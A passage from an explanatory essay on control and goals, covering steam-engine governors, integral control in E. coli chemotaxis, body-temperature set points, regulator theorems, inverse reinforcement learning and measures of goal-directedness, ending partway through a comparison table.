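Weinberger uses the governor to make a more general point about causation. In causal modelling, an intervention typically sets a variable to some value regardless of its usual causes. A "clamp" is an intervention that holds the variable at that value indefinitely.

Suppose a powerful electric motor on the shaft holds the steam engine at exactly 100 revolutions a minute, and the load rises from 50 to 70 units of torque. The arms do not move, so the valve still admits only enough steam for 50 units, and the motor supplies the other 20. If a worker starts another loom, the motor will take up that load as well, so the load no longer affects the steam supply.

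So holding the speed constant, which is often given as the governor's purpose, stops the governor from working. Weinberger concludes that intervention and control can be mutually exclusive, although people often treat the words as synonyms. The load can control the steam only if the speed is free to vary. Changing the load or the length of the arms doesn't break the feedback loop. A brief push to the speed is also harmless, since the governor responds normally once the speed is free again.

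He applies the same reasoning to traffic. Adding a lane to a busy road makes driving easier, which attracts more drivers until the road is congested again. Because traffic adjusts to the demand for travel, planners who want less congestion do better to reduce that demand, for example by charging drivers.

Clamping the speed can also reveal whether a controller has a set point. If an experimenter holds the car at 99 km/h, a purely proportional controller will supply a constant 55 units of torque, while an integral controller will add half a unit every second until the throttle is fully open. At 101 km/h the integral controller's torque will keep falling, and it will stay constant only at 100. The experimenter could therefore find the integral controller's target by clamping the speed at several values. The same test would reveal no target for the proportional controller, because its torque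 would hold steady at whatever speed the experimenter chose.

### Moderators and governors

Engineers had built the type of controller needed to keep a quantity constant by 1868, decades before the 1920s date that Weinberger gives. Maxwell's paper of that year distinguishes devices that leave a permanent error from devices that remove it, and describes working examples of both.

For a device that acts in proportion to the error, Maxwell gives the final speed as

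speed = V + (P − R)/F,

where V is the normal speed, P is the driving power, R is the resistance and F is the strength of the correction. With V = 100, P = 50, R = 70 and F = 5, the speed is 96, as in the example above. Maxwell agreed with the engineer C. W. Siemens that such devices should be called "moderators". He included Watt's governor among them, noting that more driving power still makes the engine run faster, though by much less than it would without the device.

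Maxwell reserved the word "governor" for a device that keeps increasing the resistance while the machine runs too fast and keeps reducing it while the machine runs too slowly. Within its working limits, such a device returns the machine to the same speed whatever the load. In modern terms, it uses integral control. His examples include governors by Fleeming Jenkin, William Thomson and Léon Foucault.

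Jenkin's governor, which experimenters used in electrical work, shows how a machine can accumulate an error without doing arithmetic. A spinning piece on the main shaft presses against a loose wheel. Friction pushes the wheel forwards, while a hanging weight pulls it backwards. If the shaft runs too fast, the friction overcomes the weight and turns the wheel forwards, steadily tightening a brake. If the shaft runs too slowly, the weight turns the wheel back and loosens the brake. At the normal speed the two forces balance and the wheel stays where it is, so the position of the brake stores the accumulated error.

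Engineers thus had exact regulation more than fifty years before the 1920s, and they knew about the permanent error in Watt's device. Bissell writes that, in the language of the time, the device could "not regulate but only moderate". Engineers discovered long before Weinberger that the governor's speed depends on the load, so his contribution is his causal account of the governor.

Two related developments do date from the 1920s. In 1922, Nicholas Minorsky published a theoretical analysis of ship steering in which the rudder responds to how far the ship is off course, for how long, and how sharply its course is changing (Chemistry World, *Keeping everything under control*). Stuart Bennett's *Development of the PID Controller* (1993) reports that industrial controllers combining proportional and integral action appeared in the late 1920s. The Foxboro Company announced a successful pneumatic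 version, the Stabilog, in 1931.

Instability was one obstacle to exact regulation. When Jenkin's governor was adjusted to act faster and faster, it eventually began what Maxwell called a "dancing motion", and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell showed that the motion is stable only if

(F/M + Y/B)(Y/B) > G/B.

Here M measures the inertia of the machine, B the inertia of the loose wheel, Y the drag on the wheel and G the strength of the brake. Without drag, Y and the left side are both zero, so even a very weak brake makes the governor unstable. The remedy was to hang the weight in a viscous liquid.

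The industrial controllers had a similar trade-off. Around 1920, the Leeds & Northrup Company was selling controllers with purely integral action. According to Bennett, these would have removed the error completely, but their motors had to run slowly to keep the system stable, so the controllers responded slowly to changes in load.

### A weight in place of a dial

Jenkin's governor is also a good test of Weinberger's claim that an integral controller must track its set point internally. Maxwell calculates its normal speed as

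V = V₁ + W/F,

where V₁ is the lowest speed at which the governor acts, W is the effect of the weight, and F depends on the friction. A spring helps to determine V₁. If V₁ is 95, W is 10 and F is 2, the normal speed is 100. A heavier weight, with W = 12, raises it to 101. But if the rubbing surfaces wear smooth and F falls to 1.6, the normal speed rises to 101.25 without anyone having touched the weight. Maxwell listed this as a disadvantage of the design, since nobody can keep two sliding surfaces in exactly the same condition.

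Jenkin's governor has a definite target speed and removes the whole error, but no part of it stores that speed as a setting or subtracts the measured speed from it. The target is the speed at which friction balances the weight. Weinberger's claim is therefore true of this governor only in a weak sense. Something in the mechanism must determine the speed at which the error stops accumulating, but several parts can do this together. The target is closer to implicit than explicit, although an engineer can easily change it by adjusting the weight.

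Some devices have an adjustable setting but no integral action. Cornelius Drebbel, an inventor who died in 1633, built a furnace regulator in which a thermometer operated a valve in the flue. Bissell notes that it had screws for changing what we now call the set point. Foxboro's on-off pneumatic controller of about 1922 had a cam for the same purpose.

A cruise control could also store the number 100, subtract the measured speed from it, and use only proportional action. On the hill it would run at 96 and compute an error of 4. Its torque would follow 550 − 5 × speed, as in the simplified steam governor, which has no stored number and computes no error. Whether a controller has an explicit target depends on how it was built, and is thus separate from whether it has integral action, which determines whether the system reaches its target despite a lasting disturbance.

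Watt's governor has neither feature, but an engineer can still adjust it. Changing the length of the rod to the valve might raise the bias from 50 to 70. The engine would then run at 100 with a load of 70, but at 104 with a load of 50. The adjustment shifts the speed at every load, so the rod does not set a single speed as a dial would. Weinberger accepts that an engineer can adjust the speeds, but denies that anything inside the governor corresponds to a desired speed.

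He is right if a target has to be a reference, but a target can also be a range. With k = 20, loads between 30 and 70 keep the engine between 99 and 101 revolutions a minute, and an engineer may have chosen the linkage to achieve that. Someone who measured the linkage could calculate the range without knowing what the engineer wanted. In this sense Watt's governor has an implicit target, which becomes less precise as the gain gets smaller.

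An attendant could also adjust the rod after every change of load until the engine was back at 100. The attendant would then supply the integral action, and the target of 100 would be in the attendant's instructions. Bennett describes a similar arrangement in 1920s factories, where the automatic controller handled part of the steam supply and a worker set a second valve by hand to deal with large changes in load. Manufacturers later called integral action "reset".

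### Do the arms represent the speed?

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that thinking might not require mental representations. As Weinberger summarises the argument, a computational approach to the steam engine would use one module to measure the speed and another to adjust the steam. Watt's governor isn't divided in this way, and van Gelder held that we should not think of it as representing the speed.

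One reply is that the arms do measure the speed, even though they also move the valve. Engineers have long described governors in both ways. A textbook on governors by Trinks (1919) has one chapter on the governor as a motor and another on the governor as a measuring instrument. It is also natural to say that a governor misrepresents the speed when its arms stick. If rust holds them at the angle for 100 revolutions a minute while the engine slows to 90, the valve will supply too little steam.

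A defender of van Gelder could answer that this makes representation too common. The depth of the water in a bath depends on the inflow and determines the outflow, but few people would say that the depth represents the inflow, so being a reliable link in a causal chain can't be enough. The rusty arms seem to be in error because we already know the governor's job, and the bath has no such job unless someone gives it one. Whether the arms represent the speed may therefore depend on whether representation requires such a job, and we can't determine that from the mechanism alone.

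Whether or not the arms of Watt's governor represent the engine's actual speed, no part of the governor represents the speed the engine should run at, so the governor has no target to compare the actual speed with, as an error signal requires.

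## Set points in bacteria and in body temperature

Jenkin's governor returned a machine to the same speed under any load, though no part of the governor stored that speed. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* regulates its swimming in much the same way, using chemistry instead of friction and a weight.

*E. coli* swims in straight runs that last about a second. Between runs it tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a random new direction. The cell is too small to measure a difference in concentration between its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time. When the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising, the cell tumbles less often. Runs towards higher concentrations therefore last longer, and the cell drifts towards the food.

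If the aspartate concentration rises tenfold everywhere and stays there, the cell tumbles less at first but returns to its usual rate within minutes. Biologists call this adaptation, or exact or perfect adaptation if the old rate returns completely. Without adaptation, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly tumble and could not respond to a further increase. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of online course notes, the usual rate returns across more than five orders of magnitude of attractant concentration.

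### Methyl groups as accumulated error

Receptors on the cell's surface detect the attractant. Active receptors start a chain of reactions that makes some of the cell's motors reverse, which causes a tumble. Attractant makes the receptors less active almost at once, and a slower process then restores their activity. An enzyme called CheR makes the receptors more active by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups to them. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags.

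In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model in which two details of these enzymes produce exact adaptation. CheR is scarce, with about one molecule for every twenty receptor complexes, so it is always busy and adds methyl groups at a constant rate, r. CheB removes them only from active receptors, so in the simplest version the removal rate is proportional to the number of active receptors, A. If M is the total number of methyl groups, then

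dM/dt = r − bA = b(r/b − A),

where b measures how fast CheB works. M is steady only when A equals r/b. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this condition, so the number of active receptors must return to the same value whatever the concentration is.

Say that CheR adds 10 methyl groups a second and b is 0.1, so that 100 receptors are active at rest. If a dose of attractant turns off half of them, CheB removes only 5 groups a second while CheR still adds 10. The surplus builds up until 100 receptors are active again. (These numbers are invented, and the real process takes minutes.)

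The right-hand form of the equation describes integral control, with r/b as the reference and M as the accumulated error. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) proved that the Barkai–Leibler model has this structure. They also argued that any robust perfect adaptation needs some kind of integral control, which matters because real cells are more complicated than the model. Xiao and Doyle state that a system adapts perfectly if and only if it contains an integral control variable.

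A cell without this structure could still adapt exactly by luck, but its adaptation would not be robust. *Modeling Escherichia coli chemotaxis* (van Oudenaarden, 2004) analyses an earlier model in which CheB does not single out active receptors. That model adapts exactly only for one very specific set of rate constants, and small changes to them make the adaptation inexact.

### Changing the amount of one enzyme

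Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested the idea on living cells. They engineered bacteria whose production of CheR depended on an added chemical, and filmed the cells before and after a saturating dose of attractant. Biocircuits gives the range of CheR levels as about two orders of magnitude, but the data points it reproduces span only about a fifteenfold range, from 0.39 to 5.7 times the normal level. Across those points, the usual tumbling rate rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second, and adaptation time fell from 22 minutes to 1 minute. The precision of adaptation, where 1 means a complete return to the earlier tumbling rate, stayed between 0.82 and 1.16 with no steady trend.

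This pattern follows from the equation. More CheR increases r and therefore r/b, which changes the tumbling rate the cell returns to but doesn't prevent it from returning.

The set point is thus a combination of reaction rates. No molecule carries r/b as a signal, and nothing in the cell subtracts A from it. The number of methyl groups changes with every new background level of attractant, while the number of active receptors returns to 100. The methyl groups therefore store the compensation rather than the set point, as the position of the brake did in Jenkin's governor. Like that governor, *E. coli* combines integral control with an implicit target.

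The experimenters could use the added chemical somewhat like a thermostat dial, because it moved the target. But the chemical also changed how fast the cells adapted, whereas turning a thermostat from 18 °C to 21 °C changes only the target.

### How exact adaptation needs to be

Real cells adapt less precisely than the equation predicts, partly because each receptor has only four or five places for methyl groups. At high concentrations of attractant, the free places run out. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* that precision declined as they raised the concentration of each attractant they tested. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* reports that precision also varies widely from cell to cell, with an average of 0.79.

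Imprecise adaptation may do little harm. When Neumann and colleagues simulated 4,000 cells in a gradient, cutting the precision of adaptation to 60% barely slowed the cells' climb, though it left them more widely scattered around the peak. Adaptation to the amino acids serine and cysteine deteriorates badly above about 0.1 millimolar, which is also where they begin to slow the bacteria's growth. Neumann and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have favoured this poor adaptation because it keeps cells away from harmful concentrations. The overlap between the two ranges fits this suggestion but does not establish it.

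The particular tumbling rate may not matter much either. *Site-specific and synergistic stimulation of methylation on the bacterial chemotaxis receptor Tsr* points out that bacteria with quite different resting rates can be similarly good at finding attractants. Other experiments have found the best performance near the normal ratio of CheR to CheB, so the evidence is mixed. Either way, the controller returns to r/b whether or not that value helps the cell find food. A cell with several times the normal amount of CheR returns to its own raised tumbling rate, and the mechanism registers no error even if that rate doesn't suit the cell's surroundings.

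### One thermostat in the brain, or several loops

With bacteria, biologists largely agree on the mechanism. With human body temperature, they disagree about whether there is a set point at all.

The traditional account treats the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, as a thermostat. It combines temperature signals from the skin and the core of the body, compares the result with a set point near 37 °C, and triggers shivering, sweating or changes in blood flow to the skin. Hammel and colleagues described this view in engineering terms in a 1963 paper, *Temperature Regulation by Hypothalamic Proportional Control with an Adjustable Set Point*.

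Fever is the best argument for the traditional account. At 38 °C, someone at the start of an infection may shiver and ask for another blanket, while a healthy runner sweats. If the infection has raised the patient's set point to 39 °C, 38 °C is a degree too low, and shivering is the right response. When the fever breaks, the set point drops and the patient begins to sweat.

Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, argues that each response has its own control loop rather than sharing a single controller. Each loop has its own pathways into and out of the nervous system, and a different combination of skin and core temperatures triggers each response. Nothing computes an overall body temperature or compares it with a reference. The loops work together only because they all act on the same body and respond to its temperature. He would replace "set point" with "balance point", meaning the temperature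 at which all these influences balance.

Two separate loops could look like one thermostat. Suppose that shivering starts below 36.8 °C and adds 200 watts of heat for every degree below that, while sweating starts above 37.2 °C and removes 200 watts for every degree above. On a cold day, when the resting body would lose 60 watts more than it produces without shivering, its temperature settles at 36.5 °C. On a hot day, when it would gain 60 watts more than it loses without sweating, its temperature settles at 37.5 °C. Neither loop contains the value 37 °C, but an observer would naturally say that the body regulates its temperature around it. If an infection raises both thresholds by two degrees, the observer will say that the set point has risen to 39 °C.

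Body temperature readings are not enough to tell which of the two accounts is right, because a single controller with a set point of 37 °C and a tolerance of 0.2 degrees on either side would produce the same readings. A better test is to measure the threshold of each response and see whether the thresholds can move independently. If there is only one set point, anything that shifts it should shift all the thresholds together.

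General anaesthetics lower the temperatures at which shivering begins and blood vessels in the skin narrow, often by a few degrees, but slightly raise the temperature at which sweating begins. Moving a single set point could not produce both changes. Brain damage can also impair some responses to temperature and spare others. Satinoff and Rutstein (1970), in *Behavioral Thermoregulation in Rats with Anterior Hypothalamic Lesions*, studied rats that could no longer keep warm in the cold by bodily responses alone. The rats still kept their temperature close to normal by pressing a bar to turn on a heat lamp.

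There could still be a single set point if each response has its own tolerance around the shared reference and anaesthetics widen these tolerances. But a reference with a separately adjustable tolerance for every response is hard to distinguish from a collection of thresholds. The single set point would have stronger support if researchers found nerve cells whose activity represents the shared error, and showed that artificially changing this activity shifts every response by the corresponding amount. Without that evidence, separate loops seem the better explanation.

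### Constant or adjustable

The temperature is not strictly constant in either account. Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1929 for the body's maintenance of stable internal conditions, and chose the prefix *homeo-*, "similar", over *homo-*, "same". Peter Sterling has since promoted a companion term, "allostasis", for regulation that adjusts a quantity to the demands the body is about to face. Body temperature and blood pressure differ between sleep and waking and change with exertion, and insulin rises before a meal.

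The choice of term can affect treatment. Weinberger gives the example of someone whose blood pressure is high because of long-term stress. A doctor who thinks in terms of homeostasis will try to lower the pressure, and the body may counteract the treatment in other ways, whereas one who thinks in terms of allostasis will look for a way to reduce the stress.

Some of this anticipation is feedforward control, in which a system senses a disturbance and acts before the regulated quantity has changed. For example, cold skin can trigger shivering while the core is still warm. Weinberger doubts that allostasis always needs feedforward, since a set point that slowly follows the environment "predicts" it only in the weak sense of being suited to it. Allostasis also risks becoming unfalsifiable, because if the target may move with every demand, any temperature can count as on target. Thresholds help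 here too, since a patient's shivering at 38 °C is evidence of a raised target, whatever temperature the patient later reaches.

### Two theorems about regulators

Integral control cancels constant disturbances, and the internal model principle gives the requirements for canceling other kinds. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Francis and Wonham (1976) studied linear systems in which a variable, usually the error, must go to zero despite a given class of outside signals. They showed that if a controller still achieves this after small changes in the controlled system, it must use feedback from that variable and contain a copy of the equations that generate the signals.

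A constant disturbance w obeys dw/dt = 0. An integrator with zero input obeys the same equation, because its output stays constant. A disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω obeys d²w/dt² = −ω²w, so the controller needs an internal oscillator of the same frequency. In each case, the part of the controller that obeys the disturbance's equation keeps producing the cancelling signal after the error reaches zero.

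The methylation level in *E. coli* is a copy of the first kind, so it can fully cancel a constant background of attractant but not a steadily rising one. Suppose a cell swims up a gradient in which M has to grow by 2 groups a second to keep up. Then r − bA = 2, and with the earlier numbers A stays at 80 instead of 100 for as long as the rise continues. The cell therefore tumbles less the whole way up, which steers it towards food. If the bacterium had a better internal model in the theorem's sense, one that also cancelled a steady rise, it would be worse at finding food.

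The theorem takes the objective as given, so someone must already have chosen which variable should go to zero and which signals it should withstand. For the bacterium, we can choose A − r/b only because we have already worked out that A returns to r/b.

The good regulator theorem assumes much less about the objective. Conant and Ashby (1970) called their paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which is stronger than what they proved. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a regulator that sees the state S of its surroundings perfectly and takes an action R. S and R together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of Z, which measures how spread out the outcomes are, and avoids random choices where a fixed choice would do as well. The theorem states that such a regulator always takes the same action in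 the same state.

For example, suppose cold and mild nights are equally common. High heat on a cold night and low heat on a mild one both give a room at 20 °C, while low heat on a cold night gives 8 °C. If the regulator always picks the setting that gives 20 °C, the entropy of the room temperature is zero. If it picks high or low heat at random with equal probability on cold nights, the room is at 20 °C three quarters of the time and at 8 °C the rest, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. The main step in the proof is that making the more common outcome even more common always lowers the entropy, so the random choice can't be optimal.

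A third setting could heat the room to 350 °F (177 °C) in any weather. A regulator that always chooses it also has an entropy of zero, so by this standard it is just as good. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the weather, so it is hardly a model of anything. The theorem's standard measures only how uniform the outcomes are, so a separate objective has to specify which outcome anyone wants. The theorem also doesn't directly describe an ordinary thermostat, because a thermostat measures the room and not the weather, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the explanation.

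Two papers from 2025 rework these results. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo give a precise general definition of the "model" in that principle. They show that such a model is a special case of Bayesian filtering, which means updating beliefs about a changing world as evidence arrives. Here the beliefs cover only which states are possible, not how probable each one is.

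The same four researchers prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. The beliefs may be trivial, as with a regulator that always does the same thing. On this view, the agent's model of its environment is part of an observer's interpretation and not simply a property of the agent. The theorem takes the regulation task as a premise, so we have to decide what a bacterium is regulating before we can use the theorem to interpret its "beliefs".

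### What sets a living target

Nobody designed *E. coli*, so there is no specification of its objective. One common approach is to explain the objective by natural selection. On the "selected effects" theory, the function of a trait is whatever it did in the past that caused selection to favour it. Ancestors with a useful tumbling rate presumably left more descendants, so on this theory the function of the enzymes is to produce such a rate.

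Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead base an organism's norms on its present organisation. A living thing must keep using energy to hold itself together, and each of its parts depends on others. The heart's function is to pump blood at a suitable rate because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on it. A rock has no such norms, because it persists without doing anything.

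The two accounts usually agree, but they would disagree about an exact copy of *E. coli* assembled from chemicals in a laboratory. The copy would have no ancestors, so on the selection account its enzymes would have no functions, whereas on the self-maintenance account they would have the same functions as in any other *E. coli* cell. This seems to favour the self-maintenance account, but behaviour that kills the animal favours the selection account. For example, a honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so stinging cannot help to maintain the bee. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) accept that self-sacrifice does not serve an individual's survival, and mention that it may serve the colony's.

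Neither account yields a number such as 100 active receptors. Each supports a more abstract objective, such as staying alive or leaving descendants, which many tumbling rates might serve equally well. Organisms act on narrower signals. In blood clotting, as Hill and colleagues describe it, the cell fragments that form a clot respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a damaged vessel exposes. This "marker" is a proxy for the injury, and clots can also form where they block a healthy artery. We need a standard beyond the mechanism that produced such a clot to call it a mistake, but the clotting system itself need not contain a goal. Hill and colleagues accordingly distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal.

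The describer has some freedom in choosing a system's standard, but observations can count against the choice. A sceptic might say that the standard comes from the describer, because people are inclined to see purposes everywhere. In a healthy person, "the body's set point is 37 °C" and "the loops balance near 37 °C" do summarise the same readings. But anyone who assumes a set point of 37 °C and so expects an anaesthetised patient to start shivering at 36 °C will probably be wrong.

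## Reading an objective back from behaviour

Biologists found the set point of *E. coli* by analysing its chemistry, but an observer must often infer a system's objective from its behaviour alone. Kalman studied a mathematical version of this problem in 1964. An engineer normally chooses a cost function and then calculates the control law that minimises it. Kalman started with the control law and asked which cost functions, if any, it minimises. Engineers now call this inverse optimal control.

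### Which cost does a controller minimise?

Suppose a plant has a single state x that obeys

dx/dt = x + u,

where u is the input. Left alone, x moves away from zero faster and faster, like the tilt of a Segway with its controller off. Let the control law be u = −kx. Then dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so x returns to zero whenever the gain k is greater than 1.

The cost is qx² + ru² added up over time, where q is the penalty for being away from zero and r is the penalty for effort. We require r to be positive and q not to be negative, since a negative q would reward the controller for letting x stray. If x starts at 1, the total cost is

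(q + rk²)/(2(k − 1)),

and the gain with the lowest cost is the one that satisfies

q = r(k² − 2k).

(No more complicated control law that brings x back to zero can do better on a cost of this kind.)

For k = 3, the condition gives q = 3r. With q = 3 and r = 1, for example, the total cost is 3 at a gain of 3, compared with 3.5 at a gain of 2 and about 3.17 at a gain of 4. But a gain of 3 is also optimal for q = 6 and r = 2, or for q = 300 and r = 100. This ambiguity is harmless, because these costs differ only by a constant factor and so rank every course of events in the same order.

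A gain of 1.5 also brings x back to zero, but the condition gives q = −0.75r, which we have ruled out. With this gain, the squared deviation adds up to 1 and the squared effort to 2.25. With a gain of 2, they add up to only 0.5 and 2, so anyone who wanted less of either would prefer the gain of 2. The weaker correction uses more effort in total because x stays away from zero for longer and the controller has to keep pushing against it.

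So a controller can work well enough without minimising any cost function of this kind. Its designer may have been competent but had a different aim. An engineer with a weak motor, for example, might have wanted to limit the largest push, which the cost function leaves out. When x is 1, a gain of 1.5 calls for a push of 1.5, and a gain of 2 for a push of 2.

Allowing more cost functions makes it too easy to find one that fits. The cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero exactly when the controller uses a gain of 1.5, and we can write down a similar cost for any controller. A gain of 3 minimises both 3x² + u² and (u + 3x)². An observer could never tell these two costs apart by watching this plant, because they lead to different gains only on other plants. If x became more unstable, so that dx/dt = 2x + u, the best gain would be about 4.65 under the first cost and still 3 under the second.

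### Wants and mistakes

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took up the corresponding problem in machine learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but a wide margin doesn't show that the person wanted what the reward describes.

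Observing someone in more environments can narrow down the possible rewards, just as changing the plant separated the two costs above. But this works only if the person always acts optimally, and people don't. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns: a reward function and a "planner", the procedure, good or bad, that turns the reward into actions.

Suppose a householder turns the thermostat from 18 °C to 30 °C on a cold morning and opens a window an hour later. She probably wants the room at about 20 °C and wrongly believes that a higher setting heats it faster, though the furnace is only ever on or off. But she might want to burn as much gas as possible and be choosing effective ways to do it. Or she might want to be uncomfortable and always do the opposite of what would serve her goals.

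Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless. Even if we knew what the householder would do in every possible situation, we could not rule out a single reward function without assuming something about her planner. Without such an assumption, whatever an assistant did to help her, some reward function would make the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

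The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they argue that it doesn't help. Any planner and reward together determine the behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a few more lines to become a program for the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But several absurd pairs are almost as simple as that:

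- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the householder in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative

The pair that rewards the householder for whatever she does corresponds to the cost (u + 1.5x)². Every sensible pair also has a counterpart in which the reward's sign is reversed and the planner works against the reward. The two programs are about equally long, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a householder who likes comfort from one who hates it and always acts against her own preferences.

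Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify people's mistakes in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of their purchases would have to include the size of this bias for each product. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. All of these results depend to some extent on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But even if the conjecture is false, the mirror image is enough to show that simplicity can't determine what someone wants.

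Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share many of these, because they often agree about what others want. Nearly everyone would say, for example, that the householder wanted to be warm. Knowing what cold does to a human body makes that conclusion more reasonable, but inferring what she wants from how cold affects her still requires an assumption.

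### How well does cheese predict a mouse?

An easier question is how well a given objective predicts a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) answers it with a numerical score, which it explains with the example of a mouse.

The mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse can see which. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate objective gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

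To calculate the score, we imagine a family of mice that pursue this objective with every degree of competence. Each of them behaves as randomly as its average success allows, so that we assume nothing else about it. For a single choice, these mice move towards the cheese with probability

e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures competence. A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and one with infinite β never misses the cheese. With β = ln 2, the probability is 0.8, so this imaginary mouse predicts the real one best.

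The score is the average log probability of the real mouse's moves under the best imaginary mouse, minus their average log probability under a coin toss. The first average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, and the second is ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the real mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

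Doubling every number in the objective leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the objective is measured in pounds or pence. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its moves can be predicted equally well from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative. A mouse that always goes right scores 0 for cheese, although it gets the cheese half the time. It would score 0.69 for the objective of being on the right, so a low score for one objective doesn't rule out others.

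If nobody has a particular objective in mind, a program can search through many objectives and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid where an agent must reach a corner without going over a cliff, while wind often blows it towards the edge. As they made the agent choose more of its actions at random, its scores fell, as one would hope.

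They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two. For an agent that pursued the goal optimally, the score for the true objective fell from 37.8 to 21.4. More ways of behaving now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. But the highest score that the search found hardly changed, going from 34.3 to 32.1. The agent headed for the nearest goal square, so an objective that rewarded only that square predicted its path better than the true objective did. (The search can miss the best objective, which explains why it found only 34.3 when the true one scored 37.8.)

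The search must exclude some objectives, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the objective of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the effects of actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

The score is not very demanding, because it compares an objective only with chance. A thermostat that always lights the furnace when the room is too cold and shuts it off when the room is too warm scores as high as a perfect mouse. The bath does too, if we treat the rise or fall of the water as its "decision", because the water always rises when it is below 20 cm and falls when it is above. Anyone who accepts Bennett's objection to giving thermostats goals will want a stricter test.

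### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with three variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese in the grid, so every route is equally good and a random walk looks the same as a search. In the second, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes.

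All three score zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an objective it cannot affect, which covers the missing cheese and the stone. With the black hole, both moves have the same value, so every mouse in the imaginary family moves at random and predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in a grid with no cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. This reply is weak if the score measures evidence, because nothing the mouse does in that grid could show whether it wants cheese, so all behaviour ought to get the same score.

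The missing cheese does reveal a limitation, though. A hungry mouse searching for cheese that isn't there, like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, has a goal if any animal does. But its score in this grid is zero, and would be high if the cheese were back. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there isn't one.

The black hole also shows that the answer depends on what the modeller chose to include, as Rajcic and Søgaard say. If the model records how long the mouse takes to fall in, the mouse's two moves may no longer have the same value, and the mouse can get a positive score.

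They raise a different problem with two mice that compete for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, we would have to model what each mouse expects the other to do, including what each expects the other to expect, and the calculation soon becomes too large. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it doesn't make the answer a matter of opinion. A newer method that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 addresses part of the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard explain that it estimates a system's abilities in separate tests and then measures how fully the system uses them, so a poor sense of smell need not count as a lack of interest.

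### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

The harder objection concerns how finely we should specify the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might also want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. These objectives differ in abstraction, as "21 °C" and "comfortable" do. In the original grid, they all predict the same behaviour.

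They make different predictions elsewhere:

| Situation | This piece of cheese | Any cheese | An end to hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry mouse and the original cheese | Goes to it | Goes to it | Goes to it |
| A hungry mouse and a new piece of cheese | No preference | Goes to it | Goes to it |
| A hungry mouse, with bread nearby and the original cheese further off | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the bread |
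| A mouse that has just eaten, and the original cheese | Goes to it | Goes to it | No preference |

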